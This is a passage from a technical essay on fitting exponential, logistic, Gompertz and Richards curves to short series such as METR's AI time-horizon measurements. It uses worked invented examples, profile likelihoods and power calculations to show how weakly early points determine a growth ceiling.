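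### The exponential as a logistic with no ceiling

The exponential and the logistic look like rivals, but one contains the other. Writing the logistic in terms of its starting level y₀ makes this clear:

y = y₀·exp(kt) / (1 + (y₀/K)(exp(kt) − 1)).

As the ceiling K grows, y₀/K shrinks towards zero, the denominator approaches 1, and the logistic approaches the exponential y₀·exp(kt). Di Crescenzo, Paraggio and Torres-Ruiz (2024), in *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern*, derive the same limit for the whole Richards family. The Gompertz curve also approaches an exponential, but only if k falls towards zero while K rises.

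Because the curves are nested, the best logistic cannot fit worse than the best exponential if both use the same points, scale and measure of fit. Even a series with no ceiling will usually fit slightly better with some finite K, because the extra parameter can fit some of the noise. A closer fit is therefore not evidence of a ceiling unless the comparison penalizes the extra parameter. The nesting also means that we can choose between the curves by testing whether 1/K is distinguishable from zero.

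Mathematically, 1/K can be negative. The term that normally slows growth then speeds it up, and the curve rises faster than an exponential. In the invented example, changing 1/800 to −1/800 raises the value at two and a half years from 111 minutes to 151, compared with 128 for the exponential. Most fitting programs require K to be positive. If a series rises faster than an exponential, they return the largest K they allow, and the analyst may read the result as support for an exponential even though the exponential is also wrong.

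### A logistic in hours is not a logistic in log hours

Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic to the time horizons rather than to their logarithms. For an exponential, that choice changes only the weight of each point, but for a logistic it changes the hypothesis, because a logistic in the horizon is a different curve from a logistic in its logarithm.

On a logarithmic chart, a logistic in hours starts out straight and then bends down. It never bends up. A logistic in log hours is

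log₂ h = B + A / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))),

and in its early part the logarithm itself grows exponentially, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Doubling times shorten until t0 and lengthen afterwards. The shorter doubling times since 2023 therefore count against a logistic in hours but are just what a logistic in log hours would produce before its inflection point. In their own list of candidates, Epoch AI make the matching point about unbounded curves: an exponential fitted to log horizons is a double exponential in hours.

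The two logistics can imply very different ceilings even when they agree on the inflection date. Suppose the inflection point is now and the current horizon is 12 hours. A logistic in hours puts the ceiling at twice that, 24 hours. A logistic in log hours also depends on the floor. If the floor is 30 seconds, roughly GPT-3.5's horizon, then 12 hours is 10.5 doublings above it, and the ceiling is another 10.5 doublings up, at 17,280 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

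The logistic needs the floor, B, as an extra parameter. Without it, the fit would depend on the unit, because 30 seconds is positive in log seconds but negative in log minutes, and a plain logistic cannot go below zero. Taking logs also causes confusion with the Gompertz, whose logarithm, ln K − exp(−k(t − t0)), rises fastest at the start and has no S-shape. Microbiologists routinely fit the Gompertz formula to logged bacterial counts, but Tjørve and Tjørve observe that the result is, strictly speaking, no longer a Gompertz model of the counts.

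The evidence only weakly indicates which of these scales is the natural one for ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost linearly with log human time above the flat stretch that ends at 30 minutes. For models with longer horizons, a curve in log hours should therefore have much the same shape as a curve in difficulty. This favours log hours for recent models, but it gives no reason to expect a logistic curve on that scale.

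### Sums of several logistics

Technologies often grow in waves, with a new method taking over as an old one runs out. A sum of logistics describes this:

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)),

where wave i adds aᵢ to the level, has its midpoint at mᵢ, and is more drawn out the larger wᵢ is. If each wave is ten times as high as the last and arrives two years later, every wave saturates while the total keeps doubling about every seven months. The end of a wave is then no sign that the series as a whole is near a limit.

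Jin, Ni and colleagues (*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, 2025) fitted such sums to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, using three waves for the total count. They compared the result with single curves and with a log-periodic power law, a formula used to study financial bubbles, in which growth oscillates as it speeds up towards a critical date. The comparison below uses R², the share of variation a curve explains, and AIC, for which lower is better.

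| Curve fitted to the total | R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Three logistics | 0.9996 | 168.6 |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 168.9 |
| One logistic | 0.9847 | 371.1 |
| Exponential | 0.9452 | 443.7 |
| Polynomial | 0.9231 | 467.9 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024, that it will fade around 2035–2040 without a theoretical breakthrough, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The table is good evidence against a single exponential or a single logistic for these counts. It is no evidence against a curve that accelerates towards a critical date, because the log-periodic power law does practically as well on the total. (The sum of logistics has a clear lead for academic systems, and smaller ones for industry and for joint projects.)

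The dates are also less certain than an R² of 0.9996 suggests. For the latest wave, the fitted midpoints are 2017.6 for academia, 2021.7 for joint projects and 2022.8 for industry, but 2024.5 for the total. If growth in all three groups is slowing after 2022.8, their sum cannot grow fastest in 2024.5. Their latest waves also add up to about 1,190 systems, while the fit to the total gives 1,665. The total may include some systems outside the three groups, but separate fits to nearly the same data would ideally agree more closely. The 2024.5 midpoint also lies beyond the last data point.

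As a check, a single logistic curve fitted to 16 yearly totals of the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv gave a midpoint of 2024.9, again after the end of the data. Neither series measures ability. Developers could release fewer notable systems each year while every new one was much better than the last. A cumulative count is also so smooth that even the worst-fitting curve in the table has an R² above 0.92.

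This family has too many parameters for most capability series. Two waves take seven parameters and three take ten, so fifteen frontier points would leave very little data to test the curve against. The analyst also has to choose the number of waves, and the data contain no evidence of a wave that has not begun. Ge and colleagues use a related model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for base models and one for reasoning. Di Crescenzo and colleagues keep the number of fitted parameters down by using one Richards curve whose growth rate changes after a critical date. Such a change might happen when a country with falling oil output pays for new exploration. This approach works best when there is independent evidence for the date, as there arguably is for the arrival of reasoning models.

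### A short candidate list

Published lists of candidate curves often leave out either curves that level off or curves that accelerate. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, none of which has a ceiling. It also constrained the quadratic so that it could not bend downward. These choices suited a study of whether progress had sped up, but a good fit from that list is little evidence for or against saturation. According to Ge and colleagues, METR originally compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and discussed saturating curves only informally. A list that contains just an exponential and a few sigmoids allows for steady growth and for slowing but not for acceleration.

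For ten to fifteen time horizons, a reasonable rule is to fix the scale and write down four curves before fitting any of them, with no more than three parameters each:

- an exponential (two parameters), as the baseline;
- a logistic in hours (three), for a ceiling with a late brake;
- a Gompertz in hours (three), for a ceiling with an early brake;
- y′ = r·y^p with p free (three, counting the starting level), which has no ceiling and can bend either way.

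A Richards curve with ν free has four parameters, so it is better to fix ν at a few values, such as 0.25, 1 and 4, and see how much the forecast changes. On the ECI, a straight line replaces the exponential. A quadratic whose squared term can take either sign is a better flexible curve there than the power y^p, which would depend on the index's arbitrary zero. On any scale, at least one unbounded candidate must be able to bend upward from the baseline. Otherwise an accelerating series will look like steady growth.

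## Fitting a curve to ten or fifteen points

Fitting turns each candidate formula into a specific curve. A computer can do this almost instantly for a short series, but it usually returns a ceiling even when the data contain no information about one. Most of the work is therefore in making choices before the fit and checking the result afterward.

The test case is a series of ten invented measurements, spaced four months apart over three years: 4, 7, 9, 17, 28, 33, 62, 100, 115 and 200 minutes. Each is within 15% of the invented curve with a ceiling of 800 minutes, which makes the series much less noisy than real time horizons.

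### The error model and its scale

An error model states how measurements scatter around the true curve. Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson (2023), in *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework*, call the choice of error model fundamental and often overlooked. Two error models cover most capability series. Additive errors have the same typical size in minutes or points along the whole curve, while multiplicative errors have the same typical size in per cent. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed (after taking logs, in the multiplicative case), maximum likelihood reduces to least squares on the raw values for additive errors and on their logarithms for multiplicative errors.

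Suppose a curve is 50% too high for two models, one with a 5-minute horizon and one with a 137-minute horizon. On the raw scale, the misses are 2.5 and 68.5 minutes. Their squares are about 6 and 4,700, so the second miss counts about 750 times as much as the first in a least-squares fit. On a log scale, both misses are 0.585 doublings, so they count equally.

If a curve missed all ten invented measurements by the same percentage, the last three would account for 91% of the raw sum of squares, and the last one alone for 58%. Fitting a logistic to the series on both scales, with and without the last measurement, shows how much this imbalance affects the fit.

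| Least squares on | Ceiling from all ten points | Ceiling without the last point |
|---|---|---|
| Log minutes | 730 min | 370 min |
| Minutes | none | 180 min |

Neither scale locates the ceiling well, but on the raw scale, leaving out one measurement changes the fit from no ceiling to a ceiling of 180 minutes, which is lower than the omitted measurement.

METR fitted its trend on the log scale and Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid on the raw scale, so the same points influence the two fits very differently. Raw values are a sensible choice for ECI scores, which already behave roughly like logarithms. For percentages, the sampling error depends on the score. On a 200-question test, it is about 3.5 points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%.

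### Estimating 1/K instead of K

The exponential is a logistic whose ceiling is infinite, and no program can search all the way to infinity. It is better to estimate c = 1/K:

y = y₀·exp(kt) / (1 + c·y₀(exp(kt) − 1)).

With c = 0 this is exactly the exponential, and nearby values of c give nearly the same curve. If a program searches over K instead, increasing K barely changes the fit once K is large. For the ten measurements, the sum of squared log residuals is 0.1173 at a ceiling of 100,000 minutes, and 0.1175 both at a million minutes and with no ceiling. A program searching in that region stops when further steps make no noticeable difference, so the ceiling it reports is arbitrary.

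The best value of c for this series is 0.00137, which corresponds to the ceiling of 730 minutes. Its standard error is about 0.0012, which gives a symmetric 95% interval from −0.0010 to 0.0037. On the K scale, the standard error is about 640 minutes and the interval runs from −530 to 1,990 minutes. That interval includes impossible negative ceilings and excludes the exponential, which fits these data well. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, Maini and Baker, 2025) explains why such standard errors mislead. Standard errors rely on the assumption that the log-likelihood is shaped like a parabola around its peak, which fails when the data constrain the parameter only weakly. The assumption is much closer to true for c than for K.

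If c is negative, the curve grows faster than an exponential and becomes infinite on a definite date. In the invented series, c = −0.001 puts that date 4.4 years after the first measurement. This is not a credible forecast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a model with a date of infinite ability to METR's data, and the estimated date hardly moved from what the analyst had assumed beforehand. A negative c is better read as no sign of a ceiling in the series, and as a reason to try an accelerating curve without one.

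Programs should still allow negative values of c. If c cannot go below zero, random errors in a truly exponential series can only push the estimate upwards, and a collection of such fits will suggest ceilings that do not exist.

The other saturating curves have similar forms. The Gompertz can be written with an initial relative growth rate g that decays at a rate k:

y = y₀·exp(g(1 − exp(−kt))/k).

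As k approaches zero, this becomes an exponential. For a Richards curve with ν fixed, the corresponding parameter is K^(−ν).

### Running the fit

With the error model, the scale and the parameters settled, the fit itself takes six steps.

1. Find starting values. A straight line through the logs of the ten measurements gives a starting level of 4.3 minutes and a doubling time of 6.5 months. For any trial value of c, a straight line through ln(y/(1 − cy)) gives a matching starting level and growth rate, provided that the trial ceiling is above every measurement.
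2. Set loose bounds. They should exclude only nonsense, such as a curve that becomes infinite before the last measurement. It is tempting to require that K exceed the highest measurement, but that measurement may itself be too high by luck. Multiplying c by the highest measurement also helps, because many search routines work badly when one parameter is around 0.001 and another around 4. The product is easy to read too: here it is 0.27, the share of the fitted ceiling that the series has reached.
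3. Run the search from many starts, perhaps twenty or more, combining values of c on both sides of zero with growth rates from half to double the first guess. Keep the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and keep a record of the others.
4. Check convergence. A program's message that it has converged often means only that its last few steps changed little. Restarting from slightly displaced values should lead back to the same answer. The exponential provides another check, because the logistic contains it and so can never fit worse. Here the sums are 0.1011 for the logistic and 0.1175 for the exponential. If the logistic's sum had been the larger, the search would have failed.
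5. Plot the residuals against time. When an exponential misses a real bend, its residuals form an arch, negative at both ends and positive in the middle. In the invented series, the first residual and the last two are negative, and five of the seven between them are positive. That is a hint of an arch, but random errors could easily produce it. If the residuals spread out steadily along the series, the error model is probably wrong. Ten points will reveal only gross problems.
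6. Leave out each point in turn and refit. On the log scale, the ceiling falls to 370 minutes without the last measurement and rises to about 1,000 without the fifth. A conclusion about saturation that changes when a single model leaves the series is really a conclusion about that model.

### Weights and correlated errors

Ordinary least squares treats every point as equally precise, but METR's intervals are wider for some models than others, especially the newest. Dividing the width of a 95% interval on a log₂ scale by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.54 doublings for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6. Weighted least squares divides each squared residual by the square of its standard error, so Opus 4.6 gets about a third of GPT-4's weight.

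A relative weight of a third for Opus 4.6 is probably too low. The intervals describe how uncertain each model's horizon is, but models would scatter around a smooth trend even with perfect measurements, because some releases are better than others. Adding a common scatter of, say, 0.5 doublings to each point's error (by summing the squares) raises the relative weight to about a half. The size of this extra scatter must also be estimated, which is hard to do well from a short series.

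The interval for Opus 4.6 is also lopsided, extending 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. A curve that puts the model at 30 hours instead of 12 is 1.4 standard errors away if the error is symmetrical, but only about 1.1 if the error is calculated from the upper half of the interval. A symmetrical error therefore penalizes fast-growing curves too much at the point that matters most for detecting a bend. Using different errors above and below the estimate is a crude but easy improvement.

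Correlated errors are harder to handle because the published intervals don't show them. METR (2026) reports running its bootstrap separately for each model. Someone with the raw results could instead resample the tasks once, recompute every model's horizon from that sample, and repeat. This would show which horizons tend to be too high or too low together. Generalised least squares can then use the resulting covariance matrix, Σ, by minimising rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals. METR already corrects for a similar problem among its tasks. Models tend to get similar results on tasks from the same family, so METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size.

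ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much errors in the human completion times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. In the invented series, an error of that size would put the fitted ceiling anywhere from about 320 to 1,700 minutes. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the error would grow with task length, which is more serious.

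### Signs of a failed fit

A fit can fail while its curve still looks good on a chart, so the parameter values need checking as well.

The clearest sign that the data do not determine the ceiling is an estimate equal to one of the program's bounds. For example, the estimate of K might be exactly 10,000 minutes, then 100,000 after the analyst raises the limit. In most of these cases, searching on c instead gives an ordinary estimate near zero or below it.

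On a percentage test, an unreliable fit may produce a ceiling above 100%. Three error-free, evenly spaced values are enough to determine a logistic curve, as Sandberg and colleagues note, so the effect of a small error is easy to calculate. Scores of 12%, 27% and 50% imply a ceiling of 99%. If the third score is 46%, the ceiling is 70%. If it is 55%, the ceiling is 191%, and at 61% there is none. A ceiling of 191% is impossible, and it shows that the data do not yet establish where scores level off. The analyst can fix the ceiling, K, at the highest attainable score, but it is then an assumption that the fit does not support with evidence.

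When a Richards curve is fitted, the estimate of its shape parameter ν may be extreme. When ν is very large, the curve is practically an exponential that stops abruptly at its ceiling. The fit can then place the ceiling level with the last point or two, so that the apparent saturation depends on them alone. When ν approaches zero, the fitted ceiling is often enormous. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), which fits growth curves to tumours in mice, adds that other parameters of a generalised logistic change their meaning as the shape parameter varies, so growth rates from fits with different ν are not directly comparable. Fixing ν avoids both problems. Similarly, when METR estimated horizons, giving all models one common slope predicted results on unseen task families better than estimating a slope for each.

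Different starts may also lead to different answers. If their sums of squares differ, the search has merely got stuck in some places, and the lowest sum wins. If the sums are equal, the data cannot choose between the answers. Liu and colleagues give an example in which this is unavoidable, a logistic for cells that multiply at rate r and die at rate δ:

y′ = ry(1 − y/K) − δy.

Only r − δ and K(1 − δ/r) affect the curve, so r = 0.45 and δ = 0.15 per hour with K = 3,900 produce exactly the same curve as r = 0.60 and δ = 0.30 per hour with K = 5,200. More data would not separate the three parameters, but the two combinations can still be estimated. In a capability series, fits are more often equally good because there are too few points or the points end too early, and more data could then distinguish between them.

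### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood shows how far a parameter can move before the fit becomes clearly worse. The analyst fixes c at one value, re-estimates everything else, records the best likelihood, and repeats this over a range of values. Murphy and colleagues typically use 20 values on each side of the best estimate. For least squares with the size of the errors re-estimated each time, the result depends only on the sums of squares:

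ℓ(c) = −(n/2)·ln(S(c)/S_min),

where n is the number of points, S(c) is the smallest sum of squares possible with that c, and S_min is the smallest overall. The approximate 95% interval contains every c for which ℓ(c) is above −1.92. With ten points, that means every ceiling whose sum of squares is less than 47% above the minimum. With fifteen, the margin is 29%.

For the invented series, fitted on the log scale, the profile looks like this:

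| Ceiling (minutes) | c | Early doubling time (months) | Sum of squares | ℓ(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0040 | 5.4 | 0.178 | −2.8 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 5.5 | 0.143 | −1.7 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 5.7 | 0.114 | −0.6 |
| 730 | 0.0014 | 6.0 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 6.3 | 0.108 | −0.3 |
| none | 0 | 6.5 | 0.118 | −0.8 |
| none, faster than exponential | −0.0010 | 6.8 | 0.147 | −1.9 |

Many ceilings fit the data because slightly faster early growth offsets most of the effect of a lower ceiling, as the doubling times show.

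The profile crosses the −1.92 threshold at a ceiling of about 290 minutes. On the other side, it is still above the threshold when c reaches zero, so the interval for K has no upper end. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) describes a likelihood that never drops to the threshold within the physically possible range as a sign of practical non-identifiability, meaning that the parameter could be recovered from perfect data but not from the available data. *On near-redundancy and identifiability of parametric hazard regression models under censoring* (2023) uses the same test, checking whether a profile interval is infinite in one or both directions.

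The interval has no upper end, but if growth is logistic and the error model is right, these ten measurements are evidence against a ceiling below 290 minutes. They are compatible with any higher ceiling and with no ceiling. The result is best reported as "above 290 minutes". Reporting only "730 minutes" would hide the uncertainty, and so would an interval of 290 to 5,000 minutes, because 5,000 is only the program's bound. The ceiling's interval has a finite upper end only when the interval for c excludes 0, which requires the exponential to fit clearly worse than the best logistic.

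Even the lower limit is less certain than it looks, because the threshold of −1.92 comes from a large-sample approximation and the series has only ten points. The standard small-sample correction for three fitted parameters, which is itself approximate for a curve like this, allows the sum of squares to exceed the minimum by 80% instead of 47%. This moves the lower limit from 290 minutes to about 245. A curve that slows earlier or later than a logistic would have a different lower limit, so the profile needs to be repeated for each saturating curve on the candidate list.

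## What early points reveal about a ceiling

The ten invented measurements stop at a quarter of the true ceiling, and points that far below a ceiling contain hardly any information about it. A better curve-fitting program would therefore not have narrowed the range of possible ceilings by much. An analyst can calculate how much information the points contain about the ceiling before fitting a curve.

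### Three readings

Suppose an ability follows a logistic curve, and three equally spaced readings are 10, 20 and y. For a logistic,

1/y = 1/K + A·exp(−kt),

where K is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and A a constant. The gap 1/y − 1/K therefore shrinks by the same factor in every interval, so that

(1/y₁ − 1/K)(1/y₃ − 1/K) = (1/y₂ − 1/K)².

Multiplying out makes the 1/K² terms cancel and leaves

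1/K = (1/(y₁y₃) − 1/y₂²) / (1/y₁ + 1/y₃ − 2/y₂).

With readings of 10, 20 and y, the numerator is 1/(10y) − 1/400 and the denominator is simply 1/y. Hence 1/K = 1/10 − y/400, or

K = 4000/(400 − 10y).

| Third reading | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 36 | 100 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 39 | 400 |
| 40 | none |
| 41 | none, faster than exponential |

An 11% difference in the third reading separates a ceiling of 100 from no ceiling at all. If the true third value is 38, an error of up to 5% in either direction can put the estimated ceiling anywhere from 103 to 4,000. The estimate is even more sensitive to the second reading. The ceiling disappears when y₁y₃ equals y₂², so a percentage error in y₂ counts double. With a third reading of 38, changing the second from 20 to 20.5 lowers the estimated ceiling to 114, and changing it to 19.5 raises it to about 13,700. Few capability measurements are accurate to within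 even 5%.

Error-free measurements would determine the ceiling, a property that Sharp and colleagues call structural identifiability. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* proves that the final size of an epidemic has this property in a generalised logistic model. The proof does not guarantee a reliable estimate from ten noisy points.

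### How far a logistic falls below its early exponential

Far below its ceiling, a logistic follows the exponential K·exp(k(t − t0)), where t0 is the date of the inflection point. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives 1/(1 + exp(k(t − t0))), which equals 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached. In natural logarithms, the curve is therefore below its early exponential by

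−ln(1 − f).

| Fraction of ceiling reached | Shortfall in logs | Shortfall in per cent | Delay if ability doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 10% | 20 days |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 25% | 54 days |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 131 days |

A 50% shortfall from the early exponential is harder to detect than it sounds, because an analyst has to estimate that exponential from the same points, and the fitted line tilts to absorb most of the bend. With ten evenly spaced points that end at half the ceiling, refitting the line lengthens the estimated doubling time by 18% and reduces the last point's shortfall from 0.69 to 0.17 in natural log units.

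### The chance of detecting the bend

A power calculation gives the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Here the effect is the bend of a logistic curve. The ten points span the time in which the early exponential would double six times. At METR's recent pace of 131 days per doubling, that is a little over two years.

The calculation has three steps. Work out −ln(1 − f) for each point. Fit a straight line to those ten numbers, and take the square root of the sum of squared residuals, D, which measures how much of the bend survives the refitting. Then, if each log measurement has independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chance that a two-sided 5% test detects the bend is

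Φ(D/σ − 1.96) + Φ(−D/σ − 1.96),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| First point (share of ceiling) | Last point (share of ceiling) | D | Chance of detection, σ = 0.35 | Chance of detection, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 50% | 0.277 | 12% | 28% |
| 11% | 89% | 0.526 | 32% | 75% |

A σ of 0.35 matches METR's usual 95% band of a factor of two in either direction. Error common to all models cannot make the series curve. Without it, σ may be closer to 0.2, which gives a band of a factor of about 1.5.

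A frontier that had already reached half its ceiling would probably look exponential, so finding no significant bend would be almost no evidence against a ceiling. At the higher noise level, the test detects no significant bend 88% of the time when the series is at half its ceiling and 95% of the time when there is no ceiling. A significant downward bend would be more informative because it is about five times as likely under the logistic as under the exponential, although a curve that slows without a ceiling could also produce it.

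Taking more measurements over the same period improves detection only slowly. An 80% chance of detection at half the ceiling would require nearly 60 points at the lower noise level and about 180 at the higher one, far more than record-setting releases can provide.

The calculation is also generous in several ways:

- It assumes that the analyst knows the exact pattern of the bend. This hardly matters. Adding a squared term to the straight line and testing its coefficient gives nearly the same power, within about a percentage point.
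- It assumes that σ is known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same ten points, the chances fall to roughly 10% and 25% at the higher noise level, and 22% and 60% at the lower one.
- It assumes a logistic brake. For a Richards curve with shape parameter ν, the shortfall is −(1/ν)·ln(1 − f^ν). With ν = 4, that is only 0.016 at half the ceiling, which no realistic capability series could reveal.
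- It assumes independent errors of equal size. In METR's series, the newest models have the largest errors, and their points contain most of the information about a bend.

Simulation can drop these assumptions one at a time, and takes only a few lines of code:

1. Choose a ceiling, an early growth rate and the dates of the measurements, and calculate the true curve.
2. Add random errors to the logs. For METR's series, that could include an error common to all models and wider errors for the newest.
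3. Fit a straight line to the logs, then a line with a squared term, and record whether the squared term differs significantly from zero.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to within about one percentage point.
5. Repeat everything with no ceiling. A sound test should then find a bend in 5% of the series. If it finds one much more often, the error model in the test is wrong.

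Selecting only record scores can itself bend a series, so it helps to simulate more releases than needed and keep only those that set a record.

### Why the early part says so little about the brake

Sandberg and colleagues explain the problem without assuming a particular sample size. In their growth equation, y′ = k·H(y)·y, the brake H equals y′/(ky), so measurements reveal it only at levels the series has already reached. The ceiling is the level where H falls to zero, and the inflection point is the level where H(y)·y is largest. A series still far below its ceiling has reached neither level.

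To get from the early brake to the late one, an analyst has to assume a formula. With a logistic, H is a straight line, so a small early decline fixes the whole of it. That is why three perfect readings are enough. Sandberg and colleagues give a counterexample with

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/K).

This brake has no effect until the series reaches half its ceiling, so curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 follow the same path until each reaches half its own ceiling. In the invented series that starts at 4 minutes and doubles every six months, a ceiling of 800 minutes would not affect the data for the first 3.3 years. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period could not distinguish it from a ceiling of 8,000 minutes.

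Data up to the inflection point do not necessarily determine the ceiling either. In another of their examples, the curves are identical up to an inflection point at a level of 0.5, then slow at different rates and level off at ceilings from 0.67 to 1. They also simulated two epidemics in populations made up of a small group and a large one, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so a forecast based on those 18 days of counts would have been the same for both epidemics.

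Fitting a logistic avoids the problem only by assuming the late brake, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

### Which measurements contain the information

Growth modellers in biology often ask how much a curve would move if one parameter changed slightly, a quantity they call sensitivity. For a logistic whose starting level and growth rate stay fixed, the sensitivity to the ceiling is

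∂y/∂K = f²(1 − exp(−kt)),

or nearly f² once the series is well above its start. Raising the ceiling by 100 minutes therefore lifts the curve by about 1 minute at a tenth of the ceiling, 6 minutes at a quarter, 25 at half and 81 at nine tenths.

Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007), in *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems*, show how this affects a fit. They generated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 17.5 and an inflection point shortly after time 7. The only noise was the small numerical error of their equation solver. They fitted a logistic to different stretches of the curve, using four starting guesses for each.

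| Stretch of data | Estimated ceiling (true value 17.5) | Estimated growth rate (true value 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 to 1 | 10.7 to 34.2 | 0.697 to 0.704 |
| Time 1 to 15 | 17.5 each time | 0.70 each time |
| Time 15 to 25 | 17.5 each time | 0.55 to 1.78 |

Fitting the early stretch recovered the growth rate almost perfectly, but the estimated ceiling depended on where the search for the best fit started. When only the late stretch was fitted, the ceiling was recovered and the growth rate depended on the starting point. Only data that covered the bend determined both.

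Banks and colleagues also tested where extra measurements would help, this time with random noise. Fifty readings spread over the whole period gave a standard error of 0.107 for the ceiling. Adding fifty more between times 12 and 25 reduced it to 0.060, while adding fifty elsewhere reduced it only to 0.100. The curve is already at 96% of its ceiling by time 12, so the most informative readings come when the ceiling is nearly visible on the chart. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that, for a population of cells followed for 25 hours, the ceiling strongly affected the curve only from about hour 13, when the population had reached roughly two thirds of it.

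More early points do not make up for missing late ones. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2022) simulated the radius of small tumours that grow to about 320 micrometres. When they fitted a logistic to 22 precise readings from the first five days, they could establish a lower limit for the final size but no upper one. The simulated tumours were still growing exponentially on day five, with a radius of only about 53 micrometres, so the readings contained no slowdown from which to estimate an upper limit.

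A poorly determined ceiling has little effect on the fit to existing data, because those data barely depend on it. It can make extrapolation unreliable, however, because a long-range logistic forecast depends more on the ceiling, K, than on any other parameter. *Think before you fit* (2025) warns that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions beyond the data used for fitting.

### Where fitted ceilings tend to land

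Early data can bias estimates of a ceiling as well as leave them uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues describe two systematic errors in fits made before the inflection point. These fits tend to place the inflection close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. For a logistic curve, these are the same error, because the inflection point lies at half the ceiling. In one of their simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection date kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real inflection arrived.

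Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same tendency after about two decades of fitting logistic curves. He says every fitting program is generally biased towards a low ceiling, and that noisier data make the bias worse.

Suppose that in the three-reading example the true ceiling is 200, so the third value should be 38, and that only this reading has an error, with a standard deviation of 10%. About 30% of the time, the reading will exceed 40 and the formula will give no ceiling. Analysts may dismiss those fits as failures, but the remaining fits have a median ceiling of only 116. If the series is actually exponential, half of the fits still give a ceiling, with a median of 148. Anyone who reports only the fits that give a ceiling will therefore tend to report ceilings that are too low or don't exist. Also reporting zero and negative values of 1/K removes this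 part of the bias.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1. They sampled five equally spaced points, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than each of the first three true values. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior distribution of plausible values and revises it using the data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimate averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

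Those averages are close to the true ceiling, but the prior's average, without any data, was closer than either. The prior treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average was exactly 1. The experiment is therefore not evidence that five early points can locate a ceiling. It does show that the data lower the estimate when the growth rate is unknown, though Sandberg and colleagues caution that any single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

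Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) take an even stricter view of inflection dates in *Predictability*. They conclude that nobody can calculate the turning point of a growing epidemic with certainty before it happens, and that predictions are reliable only a short time ahead. Epidemics respond to policy and behaviour in ways that capability series may not, but the arithmetic of early exponential growth is the same. This is reason enough to be suspicious of an inflection point that a fit places close to the latest measurement, as can easily happen with METR's horizons.

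### When a ceiling becomes estimable

A ceiling can be estimated when a series includes both early growth and a stretch well past the inflection point. The next table continues the ten-point series from half its ceiling, with added points at the same spacing, and repeats the power calculation.

| Points | Last point (share of ceiling) | Chance of detecting the bend, σ = 0.35 | Chance of detecting the bend, σ = 0.2 |
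|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 12% | 28% |
| 11 | 61% | 21% | 53% |
| 12 | 72% | 36% | 81% |
| 13 | 80% | 57% | 96% |
| 15 | 91% | 92% | over 99% |

With five more points, or about 14 months of data at 131 days per doubling, a test that had almost no chance of detecting the ceiling becomes reliable. Detection also depends on the early points. The earlier series of ten points ended at 89% of its ceiling, yet the test had only a 32% chance of detecting that ceiling at the higher noise level. The series began at 11% of the ceiling, so it contained too little unslowed growth for comparison.

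Estimating the ceiling, K, takes more data points than detecting a bend. With ten points, the standard error of K under the usual approximation is about 110% of K at the higher noise level and 65% at the lower. With fifteen points, it is 26% and 15%, provided that the slowdown really is logistic.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives an older, more optimistic rule of thumb, based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling should be below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives 95% for what looks like the same result. This rule is too optimistic for capability series. With ten evenly spaced points ending at half the ceiling and a standard deviation of 10% per point, the 90% range for the ceiling extends a factor of about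 1.7 in each direction. The rule is also hard to apply, because analysts can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling.

Outside knowledge can reveal a ceiling that early points cannot. Sandberg and colleagues recommend not forecasting from sigmoid fits if that can be avoided, and otherwise using as much knowledge of the underlying process as possible.

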